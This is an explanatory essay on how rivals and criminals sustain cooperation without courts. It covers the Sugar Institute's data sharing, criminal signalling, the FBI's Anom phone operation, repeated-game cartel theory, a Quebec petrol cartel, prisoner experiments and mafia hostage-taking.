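Opponents who prove a claim often have to reveal more than they want to. A firm that shows rivals its sales records to prove that it has kept an agreement also shows them where its customers are. The firm may be willing to show the records to an intermediary who passes on only part of what they contain.

American cane sugar refiners set up an intermediary for sharing information in January 1928, when they had too much capacity and were undercutting each other with secret discounts. Genesove and Mullin (1999), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, describe how all but one of the country's fifteen refiners formed the Sugar Institute, a trade association whose code required members to announce their prices publicly and charge every customer the same. The Institute never fixed prices or output, but within a year it had doubled the Lerner index,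 which measures how far the price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, as a share of the price.

Members reported their production, stocks and deliveries to the Institute's staff every week. The staff replaced each refiner's name with a code letter, added up the figures and sent the totals to members, with deliveries and stocks broken down by state. A refiner could compare its own figures with the totals to see whether it was losing market share, which might mean somebody was giving secret discounts. Genesove and Mullin found no sign that the staff ever leaked an individual refiner's report.

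A sales total hides each firm's figures only if enough firms contribute. If two firms pool their sales, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. A large firm also reveals more than a small one, because its sales make up more of the total. American Sugar, which had about a quarter of the market, refused from the start to report its sales, and several others stopped reporting theirs. The Institute responded by giving sales totals only to members who contributed to them. This worked for a while, but in February 1930 the large California and Hawaiian refinery pulled out because five others were not reporting. Each departure made the total less useful as a guide to the market and more revealing about the remaining firms. By May only four southern refiners were left, and the Institute gave up collecting sales figures.

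The refiners shared production and delivery figures much more readily. Genesove and Mullin suggest that these were less sensitive because outsiders could already estimate them. Customs records showed imports of raw sugar, and a trade journal published approximate figures for production and deliveries. Outside information also made lying risky, since a false report had to be consistent with what customs officials, brokers and customers knew. The Institute never audited its members' reports of production, deliveries or sales, though it hired outside firms to check members' stocks in distant warehouses and to investigate brokers.

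Genesove and Mullin found only one case of deliberate misreporting. Refiners were supposed to make customers take delivery within thirty days, and they reported contracts for which the customer had not yet given delivery instructions. In January 1930, American Sugar and another refiner, Spreckels, admitted that they had accepted "dummy" instructions from the grocery chain A&P and reported those contracts as if the instructions were real. A third refiner, National, already had evidence of this because it had refused similar instructions from A&P. National threatened to stop sharing its figures, then relented a week later on the understanding that everyone would report honestly.

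Much of this evidence comes from notes that Louis Place, a vice president of one refiner, wrote for about six colleagues between January 1929 and July 1930. Place had little reason to flatter the Institute in private, but he would not have recorded lies that nobody caught. The exchanges of figures were also not necessarily all collusive. Genesove and Mullin find collusion the most convincing explanation for them, but accept that better information about demand may also have helped refiners plan production.

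The refiners also met regularly, although they could already see one another's announced prices. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) finds that they used the meetings to interpret and adapt their agreement, coordinate on profitable actions, decide whether anyone had cheated, and prevent others from mistaking an innocent action for cheating. Prices are a poor substitute for such explanations because a rival that cuts its price may be trying to take customers, punishing someone else's secret discount, or reacting to weak demand.

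At a meeting in March 1929, the president of California and Hawaiian said that the company would check its sales figures and cut its price to 4.75 cents if it had sold less than its share. The company, which had not yet joined the Institute but was in contact with it, suspected that it had lost sales because eastern refiners were not enforcing the thirty-day limit. The other refiners therefore learned of the grievance, and of what would trigger the price cut, before any cut took place. The Institute's executive secretary used the occasion to argue that pooled sales figures would prevent any refiner from having an "imaginary grievance" about another's sales.

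### How criminals recognise each other

Unlike the sugar refiners, who knew who their competitors were and could meet in an office in New York, criminals have to find partners without revealing themselves to the police. Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) is about how they do it. According to Princeton University Press's summary, people planning crimes cannot advertise freely or rely on formal institutions to certify quality and settle disputes.

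*Criminal ISO other criminals* includes a passage of the book that quotes a professional thief's warning that some informers and outsiders also learn criminals' language. Gambetta concludes that proving oneself a criminal takes "tougher tests than cheap talk". A good test is easy for a real criminal and impossible for an undercover officer.

Some criminal groups test whether newcomers can be trusted by requiring them to commit a crime. In an interview excerpted by The Society Pages, Gambetta describes online rings of child abusers that require new members to contribute previously unknown images. The images are evidence that the newcomer has committed abuse and so is unlikely to be an undercover agent. They also give the ring damaging information about the newcomer, which it can use to enforce promises.

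A prison sentence also serves as a credential among criminals. According to Duck of Minerva's *Book Review* (2010), Gambetta notes that third parties can verify that someone has served time, and that many criminal organisations require it of new members. Few police officers would spend years in prison to support a cover story, but an ordinary criminal may already have served a sentence and can offer it as evidence without further sacrifice.

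Criminals can also look for partners in places where other people are unlikely to go. Tattoos are a more permanent signal. Reason's *Reading People's Faces* describes facial tattoos as hard to fake, because the wearer is announcing that he expects to spend most of his life in prison or among people who respect prison experience. The drawback of such signals is that the police can read them too.

Violence in prison offers some evidence for Gambetta's theory. He predicted that prisoners who arrive without a reputation for violence would fight more, because they have no other way to show that they are tough. Younger prisoners do fight more than older ones, but young people also tend to be more violent outside prison. Comparing the sexes is more informative, because women are less violent than men outside prison, but Gambetta finds that they become at least as violent inside it.

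When criminals cannot test a newcomer themselves, they may rely on somebody who vouches for him. Giving references is riskier for criminals than for lawful businesses, because a criminal who names his associates may expose them to the police and himself to their revenge. Vouching can also spread one member's mistake. If he wrongly trusts an undercover officer, everyone who relies on his word repeats the error, so ten introductions that all go back to him count as only one check.

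Suspicion alone does not keep the police out of criminal groups. The FBI agent Joseph Pistone spent six years undercover in New York's Bonanno crime family as Donnie Brasco. An article published by the RCMP, Canada's federal police, cites his memoirs as evidence that trust is scarce even among sworn members of the Mafia. It also cites the Sicilian mafioso Tommaso Buscetta, who recalled that members constantly suspected one another and tended not to believe each other.

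### Anom

Pistone had to convince criminals that he was one of them. In a later operation, the FBI secretly ran Anom, a company whose encrypted phones criminals bought to hide their messages from the police. The FBI relied on criminals to persuade other criminals to trust the phones.

In *Affidavit in Support of Application for Search Warrant*, FBI agent Cheviron (2021) explains how this market worked, describing an earlier company, Phantom Secure, whose phones could exchange messages only with one another. A phone with a six-month service plan cost $1,500 to $2,000. The phones weren't sold in shops or online, and buyers needed a connection to a known distributor, who often vetted them based on a personal relationship or their reputation from past criminal dealings. Phantom Secure shut down after the FBI arrested its chief executive in March 2018.

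The FBI then recruited an informant who had distributed phones for Phantom Secure and a rival, Sky Global, and was developing a new one called Anom. The informant offered Anom to the FBI in the hope of a shorter sentence on pending charges, and the FBI also paid the informant $120,000 plus expenses. The FBI and the informant worked with the Australian Federal Police to build a master key into the encryption. For phones outside the United States, the system sent a hidden copy of each message to a server where investigators could decrypt it. Users saw no sign of the copying because their messages still arrived.

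In October 2018 the informant offered Anom to three former Phantom Secure distributors, who had contacts in organised crime, mainly in Australia. They agreed, expecting to make a lot of money. About fifty phones went out in a first test, and the number grew slowly by word of mouth to several hundred a year later. Then the police shut down Anom's competitors, and criminals who had used those networks moved to Anom, which the police already controlled. European investigators announced their operation against EncroChat in July 2020, and American prosecutors charged Sky Global's chief executive in March 2021. Anom had about 3,000 active users before the charges against Sky Global and close to 9,000 by mid-May.

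The police ended the operation in June 2021. In *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California reported that criminals had sold more than 12,000 Anom devices to over 300 syndicates in more than 100 countries. The FBI had catalogued more than 27 million messages. Police made over 500 arrests in the final two days, bringing the total to 800. By February 2025, when the same office published *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty to Racketeering*, arrests had reached about 1,200. Police had also seized more than 12 tons of cocaine, 300 firearms and $58 million in various currencies, and the office credited the operation with preventing over 150 threats to life. These figures come from an agency with a stake in the operation's success, and the arrest totals don't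 show how many people were convicted, but all eight distributors extradited to the United States by then had pleaded guilty.

The vetting failed because distributors checked only whether buyers were criminals. Buyers generally were, and the informant would have passed too, having sold phones to criminals and received a six-year prison sentence for importing drugs. A criminal record is hard to fake, but it shows only what somebody has done, and the informant's loyalties had since changed. The three distributors recommended Anom sincerely, but their customers could learn from them only that other criminals trusted it, not whether that trust was justified.

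Some users limited the damage by dividing their communications among networks. Cheviron saw conversations in which traffickers arranged drug shipments on Anom but used Sky Global or another brand, Ciphr, to coordinate hiding the proceeds. Unlike the sugar refiners, who had protected themselves by having an intermediary withhold some of what it knew, these traffickers kept some information from the intermediary itself.

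## How repeated dealings keep opponents honest

Even if two opponents agree on who gets what and believe each other, one of them may still gain by breaking the agreement. If they expect to deal again, each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats, and that threat can keep both honest without a court to enforce the agreement.

### When the future outweighs a betrayal

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma round after round with the same payoffs as before: 3 each for keeping the bargain, 1 each for betraying, and 5 for a lone betrayer, whose victim gets 0. Each keeps the bargain until the other betrays, and then betrays in every later round. Let δ be the discount factor. If A always keeps the bargain, its payoffs add up to

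3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If A betrays now, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that honesty is at least as good as betrayal when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Honesty is worth 30 and betrayal 14 when the discount factor is 0.9, but at 0.4 honesty is worth 5 and betrayal about 5.7. B's threat to betray in every round is credible because, once B does so, A can do no better than betray as well.

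A risk of arrest lowers the discount factor by making a next round less likely. Suppose two smugglers would each value the next round at 0.9 of this one if they were sure to reach it. If each round carries a 40% chance that an arrest ends their dealings, the factor falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and they still cooperate. If the chance is 50%, the factor is 0.45 and both do better to cheat. A modest rise in the risk of arrest can therefore end their cooperation before anyone is arrested, even though they are as patient as before and have learned nothing bad about each other.

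If both parties know which round will be their last, neither has anything to lose by betraying the other in it, so both betray. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation that relies on repeated dealings therefore depends on the parties not knowing which round will be their last.

Cooperation also depends on each side remaining able to retaliate. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of research on business cartels, gives an example from the bromine industry. The American company Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain regions to German producers. Dow began selling in those regions when war stopped the Germans from exporting, and so from punishing it.

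Permanent retaliation is a severe response to what might have been a mistake. A and B could instead betray each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperating. A cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 in each round of punishment. One round is never enough, because a loss next round counts for less than the same gain today. Less patient parties need a longer punishment. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a discount factor δ of at least about 0.62, and three rounds require at least about 0.54.

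### Larger cartels

Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost and agree on a high price. Together they earn a profit of 1 per round, so each gets 1/*n*. A seller that charges slightly less takes nearly the whole market for one round, after which the others cut their prices until nobody makes a profit. Staying honest is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 1, so the cartel holds if

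δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each additional seller reduces the share of the market each one keeps by being honest, while a seller who cheats can still take the whole market.

A round here lasts as long as the others take to notice a price cut and respond. If a seller values profits a year from now at 0.9 of today's and its rivals need two years to discover a secret discount, its discount factor is 0.81, and at most five such sellers can sustain the agreement. If the rivals discover the discount within a week, the factor is about 0.998, and the limit rises to hundreds of sellers. The sugar refiners therefore had good reason to report their figures every week.

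Real cartels do not follow the formula closely. Levenstein and Suslow cite a study of American price-fixing cases in which 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. They suggest several reasons why collusion has no simple relationship with the number of firms. Large cartels usually had a trade association to organise them. When an industry has very few sellers, they may be able to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, so no cartel appears in the records. A successful cartel may also increase the number of firms in its industry, because high prices keep weak firms in business.

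### The folk theorem

Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If A expects B to betray in every round, A should betray too, so permanent betrayal is an equilibrium at any discount factor.

There are also many equilibria between full cooperation and permanent betrayal. Suppose A and B agree that A may betray in every fourth round while B always cooperates. A then averages (3 + 3 + 3 + 5)/4 = 3.5 per round and B averages (3 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 2.25. The arrangement is unfair, but B would get only 1 per round if refusing led to permanent betrayal. If both are patient enough, B accepts this and A cooperates in the other three rounds.

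The folk theorem generalises this. It got its name because game theorists knew the result before anyone published it. If players are patient enough and can see what the others did, then roughly any average payoffs the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means more than 1 each. For a cartel, according to Levenstein and Suslow, any profit between zero and the most the members could jointly earn is possible.

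The theorem permits too many outcomes to predict which one will occur. It is consistent with two gangs being at peace, being at war, or one paying the other for protection. A cartel that lasts for decades does not confirm the theorem, because one that collapsed in a month would also have fitted it. The players must also bargain over which arrangement to adopt, since A prefers the one that gives it 3.5 and B prefers one that gives both of them 3.

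Researchers can still test whether cooperation breaks down more often when its conditions weaken. In a study of more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, Levenstein and Suslow found that break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high, which they attribute to greater impatience. But *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates had no significant effect. Both results fit the theory if a firm's own finances can make it impatient even when market rates are low, but only the first supports using market rates as a measure of patience.

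### Price wars when nobody has cheated

All of this assumes that the parties can see who cheated. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that they often cannot, and that cartels therefore tend to collapse into price wars as members secretly undercut one another. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, instead explained price wars as a way of holding the cartel together.

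In Green and Porter's setting, as Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) describe it, every firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals sell. If the price falls, a firm may have sold more than agreed, or customers may have bought less. The firms cannot tell which, so they agree that whenever the price drops below a certain level, they will all compete for a set period and then return to the agreed sales levels.

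The prisoner's dilemma payoffs can illustrate this if they stand for average profits. Suppose both firms have a discount factor of 0.9, and the price collapses in one round out of ten when both are honest and always collapses when one cheats. If each collapse led to a price war of one round, a firm that cheated would gain 2 now and lose only about 1.5 in later profits, so it would cheat. A war of two rounds raises the loss to about 2.6, which is enough to keep both honest. Weak demand will still set off a war after ten rounds of cooperation on average, so the firms spend about a sixth of their time in price wars even though neither ever cheats.

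After a price collapse, both firms can work out that the other did not cheat, because cheating is unprofitable. They still have to start a price war, because if they let a collapse pass without one, cheating would become profitable and might well cause the next collapse. The less reliably prices indicate cheating, the longer the wars must be. If cheating caused a collapse only 60% of the time, wars would have to last four rounds and would take up about 29% of the time.

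Competition authorities therefore cannot conclude from repeated price wars that attempts to collude are failing. Green and Porter criticised officials and economists who drew that conclusion and saw no need to intervene in such industries.

A rival theory by Rotemberg and Saloner predicts that prices fall during booms, even if every firm can see what the others do. When orders are unusually large, a firm that cheats can take more business immediately, while the later punishment costs it no more than usual, so the cartel may have to lower its price to make cheating less tempting. The evidence that Levenstein and Suslow review does not settle the matter. American export cartels were more likely to end during downturns that firms could anticipate, whereas in Germany before the First World War, successful firms tired of their cartels' restrictions when prosperity returned.

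Case studies suggest that most successful cartels avoid using price wars as punishment. Levenstein and Suslow report that the sugar refiners usually ignored violations or matched them, and that bromine producers negotiated a payment from the violator. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota one year had to buy from a member that had sold less than its quota the next year. This compensation reverses the gain from overselling without making everyone else sell at a loss. It requires reliable sales figures, so these cartels worked to find out who had cheated rather than punishing every member when the price was low.

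*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand varied were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels". But the retaliation may not have caused the break-ups, since a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to punish.

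A cartel can re-form after a price war. *Understanding Price Wars* (2024) examines a price war among petrol stations in Quebec City, where margins stayed near zero for about a year starting in 2000. After the government investigated and intervened, the stations began coordinating again, with higher margins and more uniform prices than before the war.

### How long cartels last

Cartels often last for years, which would be rare if their members usually gave in to the temptation to cheat. In the samples that Levenstein and Suslow review, the average duration ranges from 3.7 to 10 years and is typically about five. Individual cartels vary widely. One in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide ingredient, lasted only from January to November 1990 because a major producer refused to cooperate, while the De Beers diamond cartel went a hundred years before its first breakdown. Among 42 international cartels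 that American or European authorities caught in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, but about twice as many lasted four to six years.

A cartel that lasts five years outlives most new American firms. About 62% of those firms closed within five years of entering their industry, according to research that Levenstein and Suslow cite. The comparison is rough because researchers could measure only cartels that prosecutors caught, that were legal at the time or that left good records. Nobody knows how long the others lasted.

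It is also unclear when a cartel ends. Copper producers formed cartels in 1888 (lasting 2 years), 1918 (4 years), 1926 (6 years), 1935 (4 years) and 1968 (19 years). One researcher may treat a price war as the end of one cartel and the start of another, while a follower of Green and Porter may see a single cartel enforcing its rules.

Levenstein and Suslow found 50 periods of collusion in 19 industries with detailed case studies. New competitors ended just over a third of them, and disputes over the terms ended about a quarter. The two world wars accounted for 15%, and legal action for a little over 10%. Cheating ended only three of the 50. In four broader samples of international cartels, "cheating and disagreement" accounts for between 24% and 59% of endings, but this category combines broken promises with failures to agree on new terms.

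The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same players and payoffs in every round, but these figures show that both can change in a market. High prices attract new sellers, and changes in costs or demand give some members a reason to ask for a larger share. The figures do not show that cheating is a minor danger, since members may have cheated little because they had invested so much in watching each other.

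### An unequal petrol cartel

Members of a cartel often differ in how much they gain from it, and those who gain least may cheat even if the others are patient. Suppose two sellers, H and L, agree on a price of 10 and each serve half of a market that buys one unit per round. H has a cost of 4 per unit and L has no cost. If the agreement breaks down, L can take every customer by charging just under 4, so it still earns almost 4 per round while H earns nothing.

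Suppose two firms, H and L, agree to split a market equally. H earns 3 per round under the agreement, or 6 once by cheating and nothing afterwards, so it keeps to the agreement if its discount factor is at least 0.5. L earns 5 per round, or 10 once by cheating and 4 per round afterwards, so it needs a discount factor of at least 5/6, or about 0.83. If H lets L have 60% of the market, L's threshold falls to about 0.67 and H's rises to 0.6. The cartel can then survive if both firms have a discount factor of at least about 0.67, instead of 0.83, because H has given up some profit to make honesty worthwhile for L.

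Clark and Houde (2013), in *Collusion with Asymmetric Retailers*, use a model of this kind to explain a petrol cartel in four cities in Quebec. The investigation, which covered 128 stations, began after a station owner told a newspaper in June 2004 that other owners were harassing him for not joining their attempts to fix prices. Canada's Competition Bureau recorded phone calls between suspected members in 2005 and 2006.

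The members had very different interests. The organisers ran large networks of stations and gained the most from high prices. A hardware chain and a supermarket chain had large, low-cost stations and used cheap petrol to attract shoppers to their stores. Ultramar, which owned the only refinery in the eastern part of the province, also had low costs. These three had the most to gain by undercutting the rest.

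Producers that sell to a few known customers can divide those customers among themselves, but petrol stations cannot control where drivers go. If all the stations had charged the same price, location and facilities would have determined their shares of sales. The cartel compensated its stronger members, Ultramar and the two chains, by letting them raise their prices after the organisers and most other stations. In Victoriaville, these three raised their prices an average of about two and a half hours after the organiser's stations, and in Sherbrooke, Ultramar sometimes waited five or six hours. During that time, they sold petrol at lower prices than the stations around them. One manager in Sherbrooke complained that cars were queuing into the street at an Ultramar station.

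The other stations understood the arrangement. When one owner told an organiser that he would raise his price only after the Ultramar station next to him had raised its own, the organiser replied, "I'm not worried, it's always the same thing." A price rise in Victoriaville took 65 phone calls on average. Price cuts took fewer, because everyone knew that Ultramar would usually go first. Ultramar publicly guaranteed drivers the lowest price in each neighbourhood, and from this promise the cartel's members also knew who was allowed to cut prices without warning.

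Clark and Houde estimate that the delays increased sales at the favoured stations by about 4% in Victoriaville and 6% in the other markets. Each of the many stations that moved early lost much less. These estimates depend partly on an assumption that drivers waited for cheap petrol and filled their tanks, and so bought a full day's petrol during delays of about half a day. It is less clear that the cartel needed the delays to survive. Removing them meant that the threatened price war had to be 27 weeks longer to deter all cheating in one simulation, but made no difference in another.

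The organisers were slow to use that threat. In the two cases of cheating that Clark and Houde document, they first tried to negotiate, using verbal threats and intimidation. A price war began only several weeks later. Both cheats were small firms, so the organisers might have treated a large one differently.

The calls are unusually direct evidence of how a cartel works, but the Bureau's agents chose which parts to summarise or quote in court documents. By September 2012, seven companies and 27 individuals had pleaded guilty, and charges against some others had been stayed. *The Retail Gasoline Price-Fixing Cartel in Québec* dates the last trial to autumn 2019. Prices also suggest the agreement worked. Clark and Houde (2014), in *The Effect of Explicit Communication on Pricing*, found that after the investigation became public, margins fell by 30% in the four cities and by 15% in other Quebec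 cities that had shown similar pricing patterns.

### Whether criminals cooperate less

People who have broken the law might be more willing than others to betray a partner. Two groups of economists tested this by having prisoners play the prisoner's dilemma. Both groups used a single round, in which betrayal always brings a higher payoff. The experiments therefore measured how much people cooperate when they expect no later reward or retaliation, and did not test the theory of repeated games.

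*Prisoners and their dilemma* (Khadjavi and Lange, 2013) compared women in a German prison with students, who were also women (Los Angeles Times, 2013). The prisoners came from the main women's prison in Lower Saxony and played for coffee and cigarettes, while the students played for equivalent amounts of cash (Reason, *Study*). When both players chose at the same time, 56% of the prisoners cooperated, compared with 37% of the students. Both players cooperated in 30% of prisoner pairs and 13% of student pairs (Freethought Blogs, *Real prisoners and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2013).

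In another version, one player chose first and the other saw the choice before responding. Among students who moved first, 63% cooperated, while the prisoners' rate hardly changed. Prisoners and students behaved identically when they moved second. The students therefore seem to have cooperated less in the simultaneous game because they doubted their partners, not because they were less willing to return a favour. The prisoners did not need the reassurance that their partner would see their choice before responding, though it is unclear whether this came from their character, from life in prison or from playing for a different reward. Results from one women's prison are also weak evidence about men in criminal organisations.

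For *Cooperation, Punishment and Organized Crime* (2016; final version 2018), Nese, O'Higgins and colleagues recruited 129 imprisoned members of the Camorra, the organised crime groups of the Naples area, along with 109 ordinary prisoners and 109 students from the same region. Each player received 10 tokens, worth €3, and could keep them or send them to an anonymous partner from the same group. The experimenters tripled whatever a player sent. If both players sent their tokens, each finished with 30, and if both kept them, each finished with 10. A player who kept the tokens while the partner sent theirs finished with 40, and the partner got nothing.

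Forty students, 40 ordinary prisoners and 60 Camorra members played this plain game. The other participants played a version in which a third player could pay to reduce the other two players' earnings. All three decided at the same time, so the third player stated how much to deduct for each combination of choices the other two might make. The table shows the percentage who sent their tokens in each version.

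| | Plain game | With possible punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 67.5% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary prisoners | 50% | 66.7% |
| Camorra prisoners | 86.7% | 65.2% |

In the plain game, the Camorra prisoners cooperated significantly more than either of the other groups. Ordinary prisoners cooperated less than students, but that gap could be due to chance. In the 2016 version of their paper, Nese and colleagues describe the lower rate as in line with Khadjavi and Lange, who actually found that prisoners cooperated more than students. Together, the two experiments give no reason to think that criminals in general are more or less cooperative than other people.

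The Camorra result is more striking because the organisation consists of about a hundred competing families, and some partners may have belonged to rival ones. Members may have cooperated because of the Camorra's code of loyalty, or the Camorra may recruit people who already cooperate readily. Members may also have kept the bargain, even in a single round, because they feared that others might identify them. One participant watched the experimenters open the envelopes with the numbered decisions, and the experimenters later posted the earnings in the prison's recreation area. The two groups of inmates were also tested in different prisons, and only volunteers took part.

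Players in this game could also cooperate without harming anybody or risking much. The extra money came from the experimenters. A player who trusted the wrong partner lost €3, while a smuggler who does the same can lose a shipment or go to prison.

The possibility of punishment significantly reduced cooperation among students and Camorra members, in the statistical sense. Cooperation rose among ordinary prisoners, but not significantly. Nese and colleagues interpret the fall among Camorra members as a rejection of rules imposed from outside, but this doesn't explain why cooperation fell even more among students, who had no code against such rules. In the role of third participant, 96% of Camorra members chose to punish a player who betrayed a cooperative partner, compared with 67% of ordinary prisoners and 57% of students. But 46% of Camorra members also chose to punish a player when both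 players cooperated, while none of the students did.

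## How criminals make promises hold without courts

Two smugglers who expect to deal only once cannot threaten to stop cooperating later, and neither can sue the other. They can still keep each other honest if each hands over a hostage.

### What a hostage has to be worth

Suppose A and B play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, but each first puts up a hostage that it values at 2.5. Each party gets its hostage back unless it betrays the other.

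| | B keeps the bargain | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the bargain | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| A betrays | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Keeping the bargain is now the better choice whatever the other party does, since it brings 3 instead of 2.5 if the other party keeps it too, and 0 instead of −1.5 if the other party betrays it. Without hostages, betrayal brought at most an extra 2, so any hostage worth more than 2 to its owner is enough to prevent it. Both parties then finish with 3 and lose nothing.

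A smaller hostage can leave them with a different problem. If each hostage is worth 1.5, A does better to betray an honest partner than to stay honest (3.5 rather than 3), but worse to betray a dishonest one (−0.5 rather than 0). The game becomes Chicken, in which each party hopes to cheat while the other stays honest.

Schelling's example is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his captive, but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive would gladly promise silence but has no way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggested that the captive could confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, or do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, starts from this story and shows why people offer hostages voluntarily. In his model, one party decides whether to trust another, who would gain by abusing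 that trust. If the second party offers a hostage that he would lose by cheating, and it is worth more to him than he would gain, the first can safely deal with him. Without the hostage the first party would refuse the deal, so the second benefits from offering it.

Lawful firms get the same benefit from the courts. In Washington Monthly, the political scientist Henry Farrell recalls Schelling's remark that the right to be sued is among the most valuable rights in business. Few people would rely on a firm's promises if nobody could sue it.

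The economist Oliver Williamson brought the idea of hostages into the study of business contracts. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguished commitments that support an exchange from threats meant to deter a rival, and considered the commitments more fundamental. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), his Nobel lecture, argued that some trades would never take place without such safeguards. It also cited Mesopotamian tablets from about 1750 BC, on which the parties to a treaty cursed themselves in case they broke it. One ruler who promised troops asked that, if he failed to send them, another man should marry his wife and rule his country. The curse works as a hostage only if the ruler believes in it and his ally knows that he does.

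A good hostage is worth a lot to the party that gives it and little to the party that holds it. Parisi (2017) explains this with Williamson's story of the "ugly princess". A besieged king who must surrender one of his two daughters as a hostage gives up the uglier one, because his enemies might prefer to keep the other. The holder also has to judge correctly how much the giver cares. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England held the young son of John Marshal and threatened to kill him unless John surrendered. John replied that he had another son and could make more. The arrangement failed both because John did not value the boy enough to surrender and because Stephen was too soft-hearted to kill him.

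Raub adds that a hostage can be too valuable if its owner might lose it through bad luck. Suppose an honest party has a 10% chance of forfeiting its hostage anyway, perhaps because a shipment disappears and the partner suspects theft. If the hostage is worth *h*, honesty brings 3 − 0.1*h* and betrayal brings 5 − *h*, so *h* must be at least about 2.2 to deter betrayal. But if *h* is more than 20, the expected loss outweighs the 2 an honest party gains from the deal, and nobody will offer the hostage. With a 40% chance of a mistaken forfeit, *h* must be between about 3.3 and 5. At 50% no hostage works. Criminals who cannot tell theft from bad luck therefore have trouble using hostages, just as cartel members who cannot tell cheating from weak demand have trouble using price wars.

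### Shared guilt in two mafia groups

The most convenient hostage a criminal can offer is evidence of his own crimes. According to eastwest's *Shared violence keeps the peace*, the Camorra boss Augusto La Torre once assembled eight of his men to kill a low-level drug dealer. He told them all to shoot at the same time and to fire at least once each, even if it was unnecessary. Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, argue that this made each gunman a hostage to all the others, because any of them could later tell the police what the rest had done. The journalist Roberto Saviano instead saw it as the savagery of a man drunk on his own power.

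Relatives can also serve as hostages without being locked up, as long as the criminal group knows where they live. In an article for the RCMP, Campana points out that eight relatives of the Sicilian mafioso Tommaso Buscetta, including two sons and a brother, were murdered during a mafia war in the early 1980s, although they had no role in the Mafia. His enemies killed more of his relatives after he began to cooperate with the state. A boss who recruits from his own family or neighbourhood automatically gains this kind of hold over his men.

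Campana and Varese tested both ideas on two groups whose phones the Italian police had tapped for several months. One was a Camorra clan based outside Naples, with branches in Scotland and the Netherlands. The other was a Russian mafia group that had moved from Moscow to Rome in the 1990s. The transcripts recorded about 1,400 contacts among 51 members of the clan and 295 contacts among 22 members of the Russian group. Campana and Varese noted who spoke to whom, how often, and about what. They sorted the conversations by task: managing the group, acquiring resources, providing protection, and investing in legal and illegal businesses.

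They then arranged the information in tables with a row and a column for every member. The first table recorded the number of contacts between each pair of people. The second recorded whether the two had shared information about violent acts, and the third recorded whether there was a relevant blood tie, which meant kinship with the boss for the Camorra and kinship with another member of the group for the Russians. They asked whether the second and third tables predicted the first.

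An ordinary regression would overstate the evidence. Fifty-one people form 1,275 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, since one talkative member affects fifty of them. Campana and Varese therefore used the Multivariate Quadratic Assignment Procedure. In this method, a computer shuffles the members' names in one of the tables thousands of times, leaving the overall pattern of the network intact, and repeats the analysis after each shuffle. If the relationship is stronger in the real data than in nearly all the shuffled versions, chance is an unlikely explanation.

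Members who had shared information about violence were in contact more often, and so were relatives. Sharing this information had the larger effect in both groups, even in the Camorra clan, where family ties are supposed to be the foundation. The effect extended to tasks that don't require violence, such as obtaining clean bank accounts, and to some that violence would harm, such as laundering money in a new territory, which shows that the men were not in touch merely to plan attacks. Campana and Varese conclude that criminals rely on family only when they have no better bond available.

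The data cannot show that shared guilt caused the cooperation. Cooperation may have come first, since two men who already trust each other are more likely to talk about a murder on the phone. A third factor, such as seniority, could explain both, because senior members may know about more violence and need to speak to more people. The same phone calls also supplied both the number of contacts and the evidence that two people had discussed violence, and people who speak fifty times have more chances to mention a shooting than people who speak twice. Frequent contact is also only a rough measure of cooperation, since partners who are quarrelling may call each other every day. Stronger evidence would be that two members began to work together more closely after one learned of the other's crime.

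The hostage's value also depends on the state, because evidence of a murder is damaging only if courts punish murder. Campana notes that plea bargains reduce that value by reducing the punishment. Any of La Torre's gunmen who informed on the others would have had to admit his own part, which would protect them all unless prosecutors offered one of them a good enough deal.

### Mafias that sell protection

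A and B can pay somebody else to punish whichever of them cheats, instead of exchanging hostages. In his 1993 book *The Sicilian Mafia*, Gambetta argued that this service is the Mafia's main business. He quotes a cattle breeder who explained that he and the butcher each expect the other to cheat, so they both pay a mafioso a percentage to guarantee the sale. The guarantee ensures that the breeder gets his money and the butcher gets a healthy animal.

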